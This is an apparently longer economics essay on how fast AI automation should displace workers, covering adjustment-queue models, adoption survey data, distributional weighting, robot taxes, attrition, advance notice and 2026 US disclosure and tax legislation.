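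This research supports slowing adoption less strongly than the other two models do. Adão and colleagues find that slow adjustment reduces the benefits of a new technology, because the gains arrive later and go mostly to future generations. A later article, *Skill Specificity and the Pace of Technological Change* (Adão, Beraja and Pandalai-Nayar, 2025), says that people may find language models easy to use with the skills they already have, but that more advanced AI may need specialised ones. If existing skills are enough, a 50-year-old clerk could move into the new work quickly.

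### What the speed model takes for granted

The biggest gap in Levy Yeyati's model is that nobody knows the real adjustment capacity. In the 2024 programme year, 37,119 displaced Americans received training through the main federal programme. At the peak of the slow path, about 120 times as many people would need to return to work each year. But most people find jobs without formal training, so this figure is a poor guide to total adjustment capacity.

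If capacity grew by 5% a year, the welfare threshold would fall from 7.2% to 6.5%. But capacity depends on vacancies as well as teachers, and it could shrink in a recession, just when employers tend to cut routine jobs.

The welfare measure counts a dollar lost by a poor person the same as a dollar gained by a rich one. On the fast path, 5,700 more people in the city of 100,000 leave the labour force, while others share productivity gains that arrive earlier. At the break-even point, the winners gain as much as the losers lose, but the model includes no compensation for the losers. Whether their losses should count for more is for policymakers to decide.

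The value of 58% for free time comes from an experiment with job applicants, who may differ from people who have stopped looking for work. If the value were 30%, the welfare threshold would be 9.5%. Evidence on life satisfaction suggests that the right value depends on what people do after they stop looking. Someone who becomes a pensioner may be happier than when they were unemployed, but a 45-year-old who starts claiming disability benefits may not be. The model also counts only the pay people lose while they wait for work. Unemployed people are less satisfied with their lives even after accounting for their lower income, so the model probably understates the harm of a long queue.

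Nor does the model allow for lasting differences in how easily people become discouraged. Such differences could matter more in a long queue. Suppose that half of the displaced clerks give up at a rate of 0.05 per year and half at 0.20. The share of each group that eventually leaves is

giving-up rate / (giving-up rate + rate of returning to work)

The rate of returning to work falls from 1.0 per year when 1,000 people are waiting in the city to 0.26 per year when 10,000 are waiting.

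| | Short queue | Long queue |
|---|---|---|
| More persistent clerks who leave | 5% | 16% |
| More easily discouraged clerks who leave | 17% | 43% |

The longer queue widens the gap between them from 12 percentage points to 27, though nobody's temperament has changed. The giving-up rates are invented, and no study shows how large these differences are after a layoff. But the example suggests that fast adoption could make psychological adaptability more important by lengthening the queue, since few people have to persist for long when they find work quickly.

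### If AI creates new work

The model also assumes that AI creates no new demand for the workers it displaces. On the slow path, people equal to 29% of the workforce eventually move into work that used to employ 65%, and pay there ends up at

(65 / 94)^(1/1.5) = 0.78

of its original level. New kinds of work could prevent much of that fall. Tawil (2026), in *The AI Labor Debate*, argues that AI could eliminate some jobs, gradually change others and create new ones, all at the same time.

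The number of people displaced may depend on how customers respond to lower prices. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (Fofanah, 2026) simulated a labour market with 300 people and 25 firms, in which AI systems competed for jobs at 70% of a human's wage. Unemployment rose by 23.7 percentage points when firms couldn't add positions. When firms could add them, it rose by 7.2 points if lower prices attracted few extra sales, and by almost nothing if lower prices attracted many.

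The simulation uses invented numbers and fixed wages, so it isn't a forecast, but it shows why occupations may fare differently. Cheaper translation might lead publishers to translate many more books, whereas cheaper claims processing won't cause more car accidents.

Even if faster adoption creates new jobs, displaced workers will have to wait for them if they appear more slowly than old jobs disappear. For example, a publisher can lay off its translators in a month, but it may take years to expand into new languages.

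### Whether a long transition could feel worse

A slow transition gives people more time to find work, but it may also give them more years of worrying about losing it. Suppose again that worry lowers the life satisfaction of each of 100 clerks by a quarter of a point, and that unemployment lowers it by another three quarters. This time their office will cut 20 posts over either four years or fifteen. The worry lasts until the layoffs end, and unemployment lasts three years in the fast transition and one year in the slow one.

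fast: 100 × 0.25 × 4 + 20 × 0.75 × 3 = 145

slow: 100 × 0.25 × 15 + 20 × 0.75 × 1 = 390

If workers worry equally in each year of either transition, the slow one causes a far larger total loss, measured in points of satisfaction multiplied by years, almost entirely because of worry. But the risk of being laid off in any one year is lower when the cuts take longer. If worry falls in proportion to that risk, it accounts for a loss of 100 point-years in both transitions, and the slow one has the smaller total loss, at 115.

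The evidence is mixed. Many American workers were already worried about AI in 2024, when few people had lost jobs to it, so worry doesn't depend only on the current risk. But the German study of occupations exposed to AI found no clear effect on life satisfaction. No study has compared a fast and a slow version of the same transition.

The sums also leave out early deaths and people who never work again. Both would count heavily against the fast transition if it led more people to leave the labour force for good. An employer can also reduce uncertainty without speeding up, for example by announcing that it won't dismiss anyone for three years and will cut posts only as people retire.

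### How fast adoption is likely to be

Some researchers expect organisations to slow AI's effects without government help. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society but were still "normal" technologies. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect AI to keep improving quickly, but they think the speed of human and organisational change will limit its effects on society. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. An insurer might similarly have to reorganise its records and satisfy regulators before software could settle claims.

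Surveys of employers give this argument some support. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports a Census Bureau survey from November 2025 to February 2026 in which 95.7% of firms said AI had not changed their total employment in the previous six months, 2.3% said it had increased it, and 2.0% said it had reduced it. These figures can miss changes in whom firms hire, and they don't show how many jobs the 2.0% of firms that reduced employment cut.

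But first use of AI is spreading quickly. Levy Yeyati cites research showing that workplaces have taken up generative AI faster than they took up personal computers. In the Census survey, the share of businesses using AI to produce goods or services rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% in late 2025. The Bureau then began asking about use in any part of the business. By that measure, the share was 17.3% in November 2025 and 24.6% by early October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (Willison, 2026) reports that the share among firms with at least 250 employees rose from around 30% in February to 40.7% in October.

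These figures allow a rough comparison with the model. If adoption follows the same S-shaped curve and every business eventually uses AI, then two survey results, p₁ and p₂, give the speed:

κ = [ln(p₂ / (1 − p₂)) − ln(p₁ / (1 − p₁))] / years between them

For all businesses under the new wording, this is (−1.12 + 1.56) / 0.88, or about 0.5.

| Businesses and survey wording | Speed (κ) | Years from 10% to 90% |
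|---|---|---|
| All, old wording, 2023–2025 | about 0.5 | about 9 |
| All, new wording, 2025–2026 | about 0.5 | about 9 |
| 250 or more employees, new wording, 2026 | about 0.7 | about 6 |

All three fall between Levy Yeyati's slow and fast paths. But they describe how quickly businesses start using AI, not how quickly it takes over work. An insurer whose clerks draft a few letters with a chatbot counts the same as one that has automated its claims department. Automating work may take much longer than starting to use AI, so displacement could be slower than these figures suggest.

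Higher adoption rates are even less useful for this comparison. Benaich (2026), in *AI adoption in 2026*, reports that 55.9% of American businesses in data from the payments company Ramp paid for an AI product in September 2026. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) describes this as more than half of all businesses, but Ramp's data cover only a sample, which may not be representative. In a McKinsey survey Benaich also cites, nearly nine in ten respondents said their organisations regularly used AI, but more than a third of them worked for organisations with over $1 billion in revenue.

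Kapoor and colleagues are probably right that most organisations will take longer to reorganise their work than to buy the software, so on present evidence the 4.4-year path looks too fast for the economy as a whole. But the obstacles may not slow every employer equally. Once regulators accept one insurer's automated claims system, other insurers can buy a similar one without repeating all the work.

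Change can also be faster in one place than the national average. Levy Yeyati puts all displaced workers in a single queue, but Peter can't use a vacancy or a training place on the other side of the country. If the two largest offices in his town closed their claims departments in the same month, he would be in a long queue even if the national transition took thirty years.

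## Whether to slow deployment, and by what means

A slower transition would shorten Peter's queue but also make everyone else wait for whatever AI has to offer. Suppose an insurer's new software would save each of its 10 million customers $20 and cost each of the 1,000 clerks it replaces $100,000 in lost pay. The customers would gain $200 million in total, and the clerks would lose $100 million. Hardly any customer would notice the saving, while some clerks would lose their homes.

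In 1939, the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed a test for such cases. A change passes the Kaldor-Hicks test if the winners gain enough to compensate the losers in full and still be better off. The software passes because the customers could give every clerk $100,000 and keep $100 million between them, but the test doesn't require the customers to pay anything.

The economist Amartya Sen objected that asking whether the winners could compensate the losers is either unnecessary or unconvincing. If the winners do compensate them, nobody is worse off and there is little to dispute. If they don't, a clerk who has lost her home gains nothing from knowing that they could have compensated her.

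Small losses may even out over many changes, because a clerk who loses from claims software gains from cheaper medicines and better phones. That's less plausible for someone who loses a fifth of his pay for twenty years. The same kinds of people (older, less educated, far from a big city) also tend to lose most each time.

Full compensation is also hard to arrange. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2017), in *Should Robots be Taxed?*, point out that if a government could tax each type of worker separately, it could always share the gains from new technology so that everyone benefited. In practice, a tax office can see what people earn but not who would have earned more without the technology.

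### Giving some losses more weight

A government can instead count a dollar as worth more to some people than to others:

weighted result = Σ wᵢ × Δᵢ, where wᵢ = (average income / income of person i)^η

Δᵢ is person i's gain or loss in dollars, and wᵢ is the distributional weight on it. η sets how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as income rises. If η is 0, every dollar counts the same. If η is 1, a dollar counts double for someone on half the average income and a quarter as much for someone on four times the average.

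Suppose that clerks' losses get a weight of 1.3 and customers' gains a weight of 1. The insurer's software still comes out ahead, by $200 million − 1.3 × $100 million = $70 million, and it would take a weight above 2 to reject it. The weight does change the answer for a technology that makes nine people $5,000 better off and one person $40,000 worse off:

9 × $5,000 − 1.3 × $40,000 = −$7,000

Weights based on people's starting incomes still understate large losses, because each further dollar lost hurts more than the last. Suppose all ten people start on $50,000 and the value of income rises with its logarithm, which corresponds to an η of 1. The nine gains of $5,000 are worth 9 × $50,000 × ln(55/50), or about $43,000, and the one loss of $40,000 counts as $50,000 × ln(50/10), or about $80,000. The loss outweighs the gains by almost two to one, even though everyone started with the same income.

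Levy Yeyati gives displaced workers no extra weight when he calculates that AI must raise productivity by 7.2% to justify the fast path. Giving their losses extra weight multiplies that threshold by the weight. The weights in this table are only illustrative.

| Weight on displaced workers' losses | Threshold, main scenario | Threshold, double the adjustment capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.2% | 3.4% |
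| 1.3 | 9.4% | 4.4% |
| 2 | 14.4% | 6.8% |

A weight of 1.3 is enough to raise the threshold to 9.4%, the highest of the three productivity estimates he uses. This weight is modest, since with an η of 1 it applies to someone whose income is 77% of the average. With double the capacity, the same weight raises the threshold above the middle estimate of 4.1%, an estimate that would otherwise have justified the fast path.

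A lower weight on gains to rich people has the same effect. If half of the gains go to people whose dollars count fully and half to people whose dollars count half as much, the average weight is 0.75, and the threshold becomes 7.2 / 0.75 = 9.6%. But some people AI displaces will be well-paid programmers, and some of those who gain will be poor customers, so weighting by income won't always favour a slower pace.

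Many economists would rather leave such weights out of decisions about technology and help the losers through taxes and benefits. If it costs taxpayers $1.30 to get $1 to a displaced clerk, then giving up $2 of gains from AI to spare her a $1 loss is wasteful. This argument is strong where the help arrives, but weak in a country where most displaced workers get a few months of benefits and nothing afterwards.

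### Losses that people get used to

After some years, Peter may stop minding his lower pay. Measured only by life satisfaction, his loss would then be over.

Sen thought this way of counting was a mistake, because people who can expect little often learn to want little. Philosophers call such wants adaptive preferences. Sen cited a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine, in which nearly half of the widowers but hardly any of the widows described their health as poor. Widows were usually more deprived, but a government that relied on these answers would have sent its doctors to the men.

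Some people adapt to losing work by finding something else they value, and others by giving up hope. A former clerk who sees more of her grandchildren and wouldn't take her old job back might rate her life at 7 out of 10, but so might a man who says he is fine because he no longer hopes to work again. Lost pay, worse health and fewer choices are harms even to people who have got used to them, so it seems wrong to stop counting these losses merely because people have stopped complaining.

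It is unclear whether people who adapt slowly have a stronger claim to assistance. If two clerks are each one point less satisfied after a layoff, one for a year and the other for five, the second suffers five times as much in total. She didn't choose her temperament, so it's hard to see why her suffering should count for less. But a rule that gave more to people who stayed unhappy would penalise those who made an effort to recover, and nobody can reliably identify slow adapters in advance.

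A government can direct help mostly to people who adapt slowly, without a personality test, by linking that help to how long the harm lasts. For example, it can pay benefits for as long as someone is out of work and provide treatment for anyone who is depressed. Slow adapters also strengthen the case for a slower transition, because they raise the average harm of a layoff even if no one knows who they are.

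### Taxing automation

Economists usually advise against taxing machines, because the tax leads firms to use more labour and materials than they need. Guerreiro and colleagues make an exception for workers who are already in routine jobs and can't change occupation.

Suppose the government wants to give $10,000 to anyone who earns only $30,000 a year. A clerk paid $15 an hour earns that in 2,000 hours. An engineer paid $60 an hour could earn it in 500 hours, collect the same $10,000 and take the rest of the year off. This risk limits how much the government can give. In the model, a tax on robots raises the demand for routine work and narrows the pay gap, so fewer engineers would be tempted to cut their hours and the government can give clerks more.

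Guerreiro and colleagues estimate that the best tax on robots is 7% of their price in the first decade, 3% in the second, 1% in the third and nothing after that. By then the workers who could not switch have retired, and younger people have chosen their careers knowing about robots. Employers pay the tax, though they may pass some of it on to customers.

Costinot and Werning (2022), in *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*, used estimates of how robots had changed American wages at different income levels to calculate the best tax rate on robots. Their April 2022 draft put it between 3.8% and 6.4%. The published version puts it between 1% and 3.7%, according to Dizikes (2022), in *Should we tax robots?*. Werning told Dizikes that people who want a steep robot tax are "qualitatively right, but quantitatively off". The best rate may fall as robots spread, because each additional robot does less to widen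 the pay gap.

Taxes this small would hardly slow AI. If software costs $10,000 a year and replaces a clerk who earns $45,000, a 7% tax adds $700, and the insurer still saves $34,300 a year. An American employer already saves about $3,400 a year in payroll tax by replacing that clerk, so the tax system would still favour the software. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes this advantage and suggests a tax on companies' use of AI, which would replace some of the lost payroll tax and make replacing people slightly more expensive.

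Both robot-tax studies are about pay gaps and leave out how one layoff makes other displaced workers wait longer. Guerreiro and colleagues also treat each decade as a single period, so their model can't distinguish a four-year transition from a nine-year one.

A tax meant to change the timing of layoffs would have to be much larger. If average earnings are $60,000, the tax per layoff would have to be about $77,000 at the peak of the slow path and $28,000 five years later to cover what a layoff costs other displaced workers in Levy Yeyati's model. An insurer could then save nearly $50,000 in tax per layoff by waiting those five years.

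Another reason to tax automation is that unemployed people buy less. In *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), each of N firms bears only 1/N of the sales lost through its own automation, and the tax charges it for the rest. If ten similar firms share a market and one of them replaces a worker, removing $20,000 of spending, that firm loses $2,000 in sales and the tax should be $18,000. This may overstate the problem if automation lowers prices and customers spend the savings elsewhere.

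### Warning people before a layoff

Advance notice lets people look for work while they still have a salary. The usual American rule is 60 days. If an insurer no longer needs a clerk who earns $45,000 a year, keeping her for that long costs it about $7,500, minus the value of any work she still does. If she takes three months to find a new job, she is paid for the first two. Notice also gives local colleges and the employment office time to prepare.

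Two months' notice of a layoff makes little difference to someone who will wait two years for another job. Notice doesn't create vacancies, and it makes workers start worrying about losing their jobs sooner. It's cheap and useful when jobs are available, but it delays each layoff only by weeks.

### Cutting jobs without dismissing anyone

An employer can also shrink its workforce by not replacing workers who leave. The classic example is a 1960 agreement between shipping employers on the American West Coast and the dockworkers' union led by Harry Bridges. The union gave up rules that had limited the use of machines and the size of loads. In return, the employers paid about $29 million into a fund over five and a half years. They promised that the new methods would not lead to layoffs of fully registered dockworkers, guaranteed these workers minimum weekly earnings and gave them cash when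 they retired, with an option to retire early.

The earnings guarantee never had to pay out, because the ports handled more and more cargo. But casual and partly registered dockworkers got none of these guarantees. Few office workers have a union that can stop an employer from using new software, and cheaper claims processing won't bring more claims the way cheaper shipping brought more cargo.

Attrition can shrink a workforce faster than people might expect. If an insurer has 1,000 clerks and a tenth of them leave each year, it can halve the department in about six and a half years without dismissing anyone. Meanwhile, it would pay for about 1,460 years of clerical work that software could have done, or nearly three years' pay for each of the 500 layoffs it avoids. Offering volunteers two years' pay to leave would therefore be cheaper.

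Cutting jobs through attrition also hurts young people, because it reduces hiring. If the insurer had dismissed 500 clerks on the first day, it would still have had to replace a tenth of the remaining 500 every year, and would have hired about 330 people in the time attrition took to eliminate the same number of jobs. Under attrition it hires none of them. American employers already seem to be cutting jobs exposed to AI mainly through attrition, so a rule favouring it would protect Peter partly at the expense of a 23-year-old looking for her first job.

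### Phasing changes and adding places

Phasing job cuts can help even if the overall pace stays the same. Suppose an insurer has 20 clerks in each of four towns, each town can find work for five clerks a year, and the insurer plans to cut 20 posts a year. If it closes one office a year, 20 clerks in one town start looking for work at the same time, and some wait up to four years. If it cuts five posts a year in every town, everyone can find work within a year. The insurer pays for this, because it has to run four half-empty offices alongside the new software.

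A regulator could also let firms automate in some regions before others. Researchers could then compare similar regions with and without the automation. If displaced workers in the early regions did badly, the regulator could still change the plan for the rest.

The alternative to slowing down is to get more people back to work each year. Doubling adjustment capacity in a city of 100,000 workers would take another 2,625 training places a year. At $50,000 each, roughly what the public spent on a worker who retrained under Trade Adjustment Assistance, the places would cost $131 million a year, or about $1,300 per worker in the city. Taxpayers would pay, and the gains from AI could arrive without delay. But colleges need years to hire teachers, and retraining workers doesn't ensure there are jobs for them. Delaying deployment by a few years is worth more if the city uses the time to add training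 places.

### What a delay would cost

Patients are among the people a delay would harm. Suppose a general slowdown spares 100,000 workers from losing their jobs this year, and that losing them would have raised their death rate from 4 to 8 per 1,000. The slowdown prevents 400 deaths. If it also delays a diagnostic tool that would have saved 1,000 patients, it causes more deaths than it prevents. Those patients matter as much as the workers, even though nobody will ever be able to identify them.

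The benefits could also be much larger than those estimated in Levy Yeyati's model. If AI eventually raised productivity by 20% while still automating 35% of work, only a weight of about 2.8 on workers' losses would justify the slow path. Costinot and Werning state in the abstract of an earlier version of *Robots, Trade, and Luddism* that technological progress is always welcome, even when a government has only limited taxes for sharing the gains. That result assumes the government uses those taxes well. In the 2022 draft, they accept that a society with no way to redistribute may reasonably prefer the status quo.

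Competition makes it hard for one company to delay automation alone. An insurer that keeps its clerks while a rival automates may lose its customers and then have to dismiss the clerks anyway. A national rule for all insurers would remove the threat from domestic rivals, but insurers could send the work to firms abroad, and exporters under a similar rule could lose sales to competitors in countries that adopted AI sooner.

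China shows that a government can protect some workers while encouraging adoption. *China's courts side with workers displaced by AI, but job anxiety persists* (Pak, 2026) reports that the country's leaders are pushing companies to use AI, but its courts have sided with workers displaced by it. As the title suggests, the rulings haven't stopped people from worrying.

A company can evade any rule that depends on what counts as AI by buying software with AI built in, hiring a contractor that has already automated, or saying that weak sales caused a layoff. *The AI Layoff Trap* suggests that purchasing records may make automation easier to observe. Those records would show that an insurer had bought a chatbot, but not whether the chatbot helped its clerks write better letters or replaced them.

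Even honest employers may not know which uses of AI displace people. Suppose one insurer automates, cuts its prices and keeps all its staff. It takes customers from a second insurer, which uses no AI and has to lay off 50 clerks as a result. The second insurer would have to pay a tax on layoffs, and neither would have to pay a tax on replacing staff with AI. A tax on all use of AI would apply to the first insurer, but also to a hospital that uses an AI diagnostic tool.

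This is the best argument against slowing AI in general. It is weaker against advance notice, buyouts and phased office closures, because these apply to layoffs whatever their cause and leave hospitals free to use the tool. Any temporary protection risks becoming permanent. In the model of Guerreiro and colleagues, the government does best by promising to end the robot tax, but when the time comes it would always gain from breaking the promise.

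### Laws and bills in late 2026

American states have so far required employers to disclose layoffs caused by AI, but not to delay them. California's governor signed the best-known law, SB 951, on 30 September 2026. The law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 951* (2026), covers workplaces with 75 or more employees. When AI or other automation is a substantial cause of a mass layoff, the employer must state how many jobs it is cutting for that reason, which tasks it will automate and what type of system will do them. The state will publish quarterly summaries.

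The law doesn't change the 60-day notice period, the thresholds or the penalties, according to Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* (2026). A mass layoff still means laying off at least 50 people within 30 days, so an insurer that lays off 20 clerks doesn't have to report the layoffs.

Earlier drafts of the law went further. CalMatters' *SB 951* (2026) describes a version that would have required 90 days' notice for layoffs of 25 people or a quarter of the workforce, whichever was less. At larger employers, displaced workers would also have had the first chance at other jobs. Employers would have had to notify the state when they stopped hiring for an occupation because of AI, which might have revealed some of the harm to young people. The final law only requires the state to report on AI and hiring by January 2028.

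Since 2025, New York has required employers to say in their layoff notices whether AI was involved. *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) reports that none said it was in the first year. Nationally, employers' announcements had attributed 142,393 job cuts to AI by the end of November 2026. These cuts rose sharply again after three quiet months, this time with insurers among the companies citing AI. The two counts cover different places and different layoffs, but the zero in New York suggests that employers avoid admitting AI's role when they have to report it to the state. Connecticut began requiring similar disclosures in October.

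Another New York bill would require businesses with more than 50 employees to report yearly on AI's effects, according to the Post-Journal's *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement* (2026). The reports could show reduced hiring as well as layoffs. In late August, the bill's sponsors were still urging the governor to sign it. In June, House members introduced their own version of the Hawley-Warner reporting bill.

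The tax proposals in Congress would mostly raise money for workers. Representative Casar announced a bill in August in *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026). *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that it would tax tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models process. If AI caused mass unemployment, the money would pay for jobs in construction, child care and elder care. *Tech Taxes Would Drive Sen. Mark Kelly’s Labor-Focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that Senator Mark Kelly's bill would tax AI and digital advertising at the largest technology companies to fund worker programmes and higher unemployment benefits. *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (CBS News, 2026) reports that in October Senator Ron Wyden proposed extending unemployment benefits to 52 weeks if the jobless rate jumps.

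A token tax falls on every use of AI, whether or not that use displaces a worker. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists several groups of taxes, including automation taxes, which employers would pay, and taxes on data centres, chips, data and AI companies. Some governments have been cautious about automation taxes. Dizikes reports that South Korea has reduced its incentives for firms to install robots, and that European Union policymakers considered a robot tax but did not adopt one.

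In a speech in early December, Senator Bernie Sanders called for a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence, and named job security among his concerns, according to Giella (2026), in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*. Gioino (2026), in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*, expects him to try again in January with a Senate majority behind him. A pause on new models could limit how much work AI eventually takes over, but it wouldn't stop an insurer from automating its claims department with the models already on sale.
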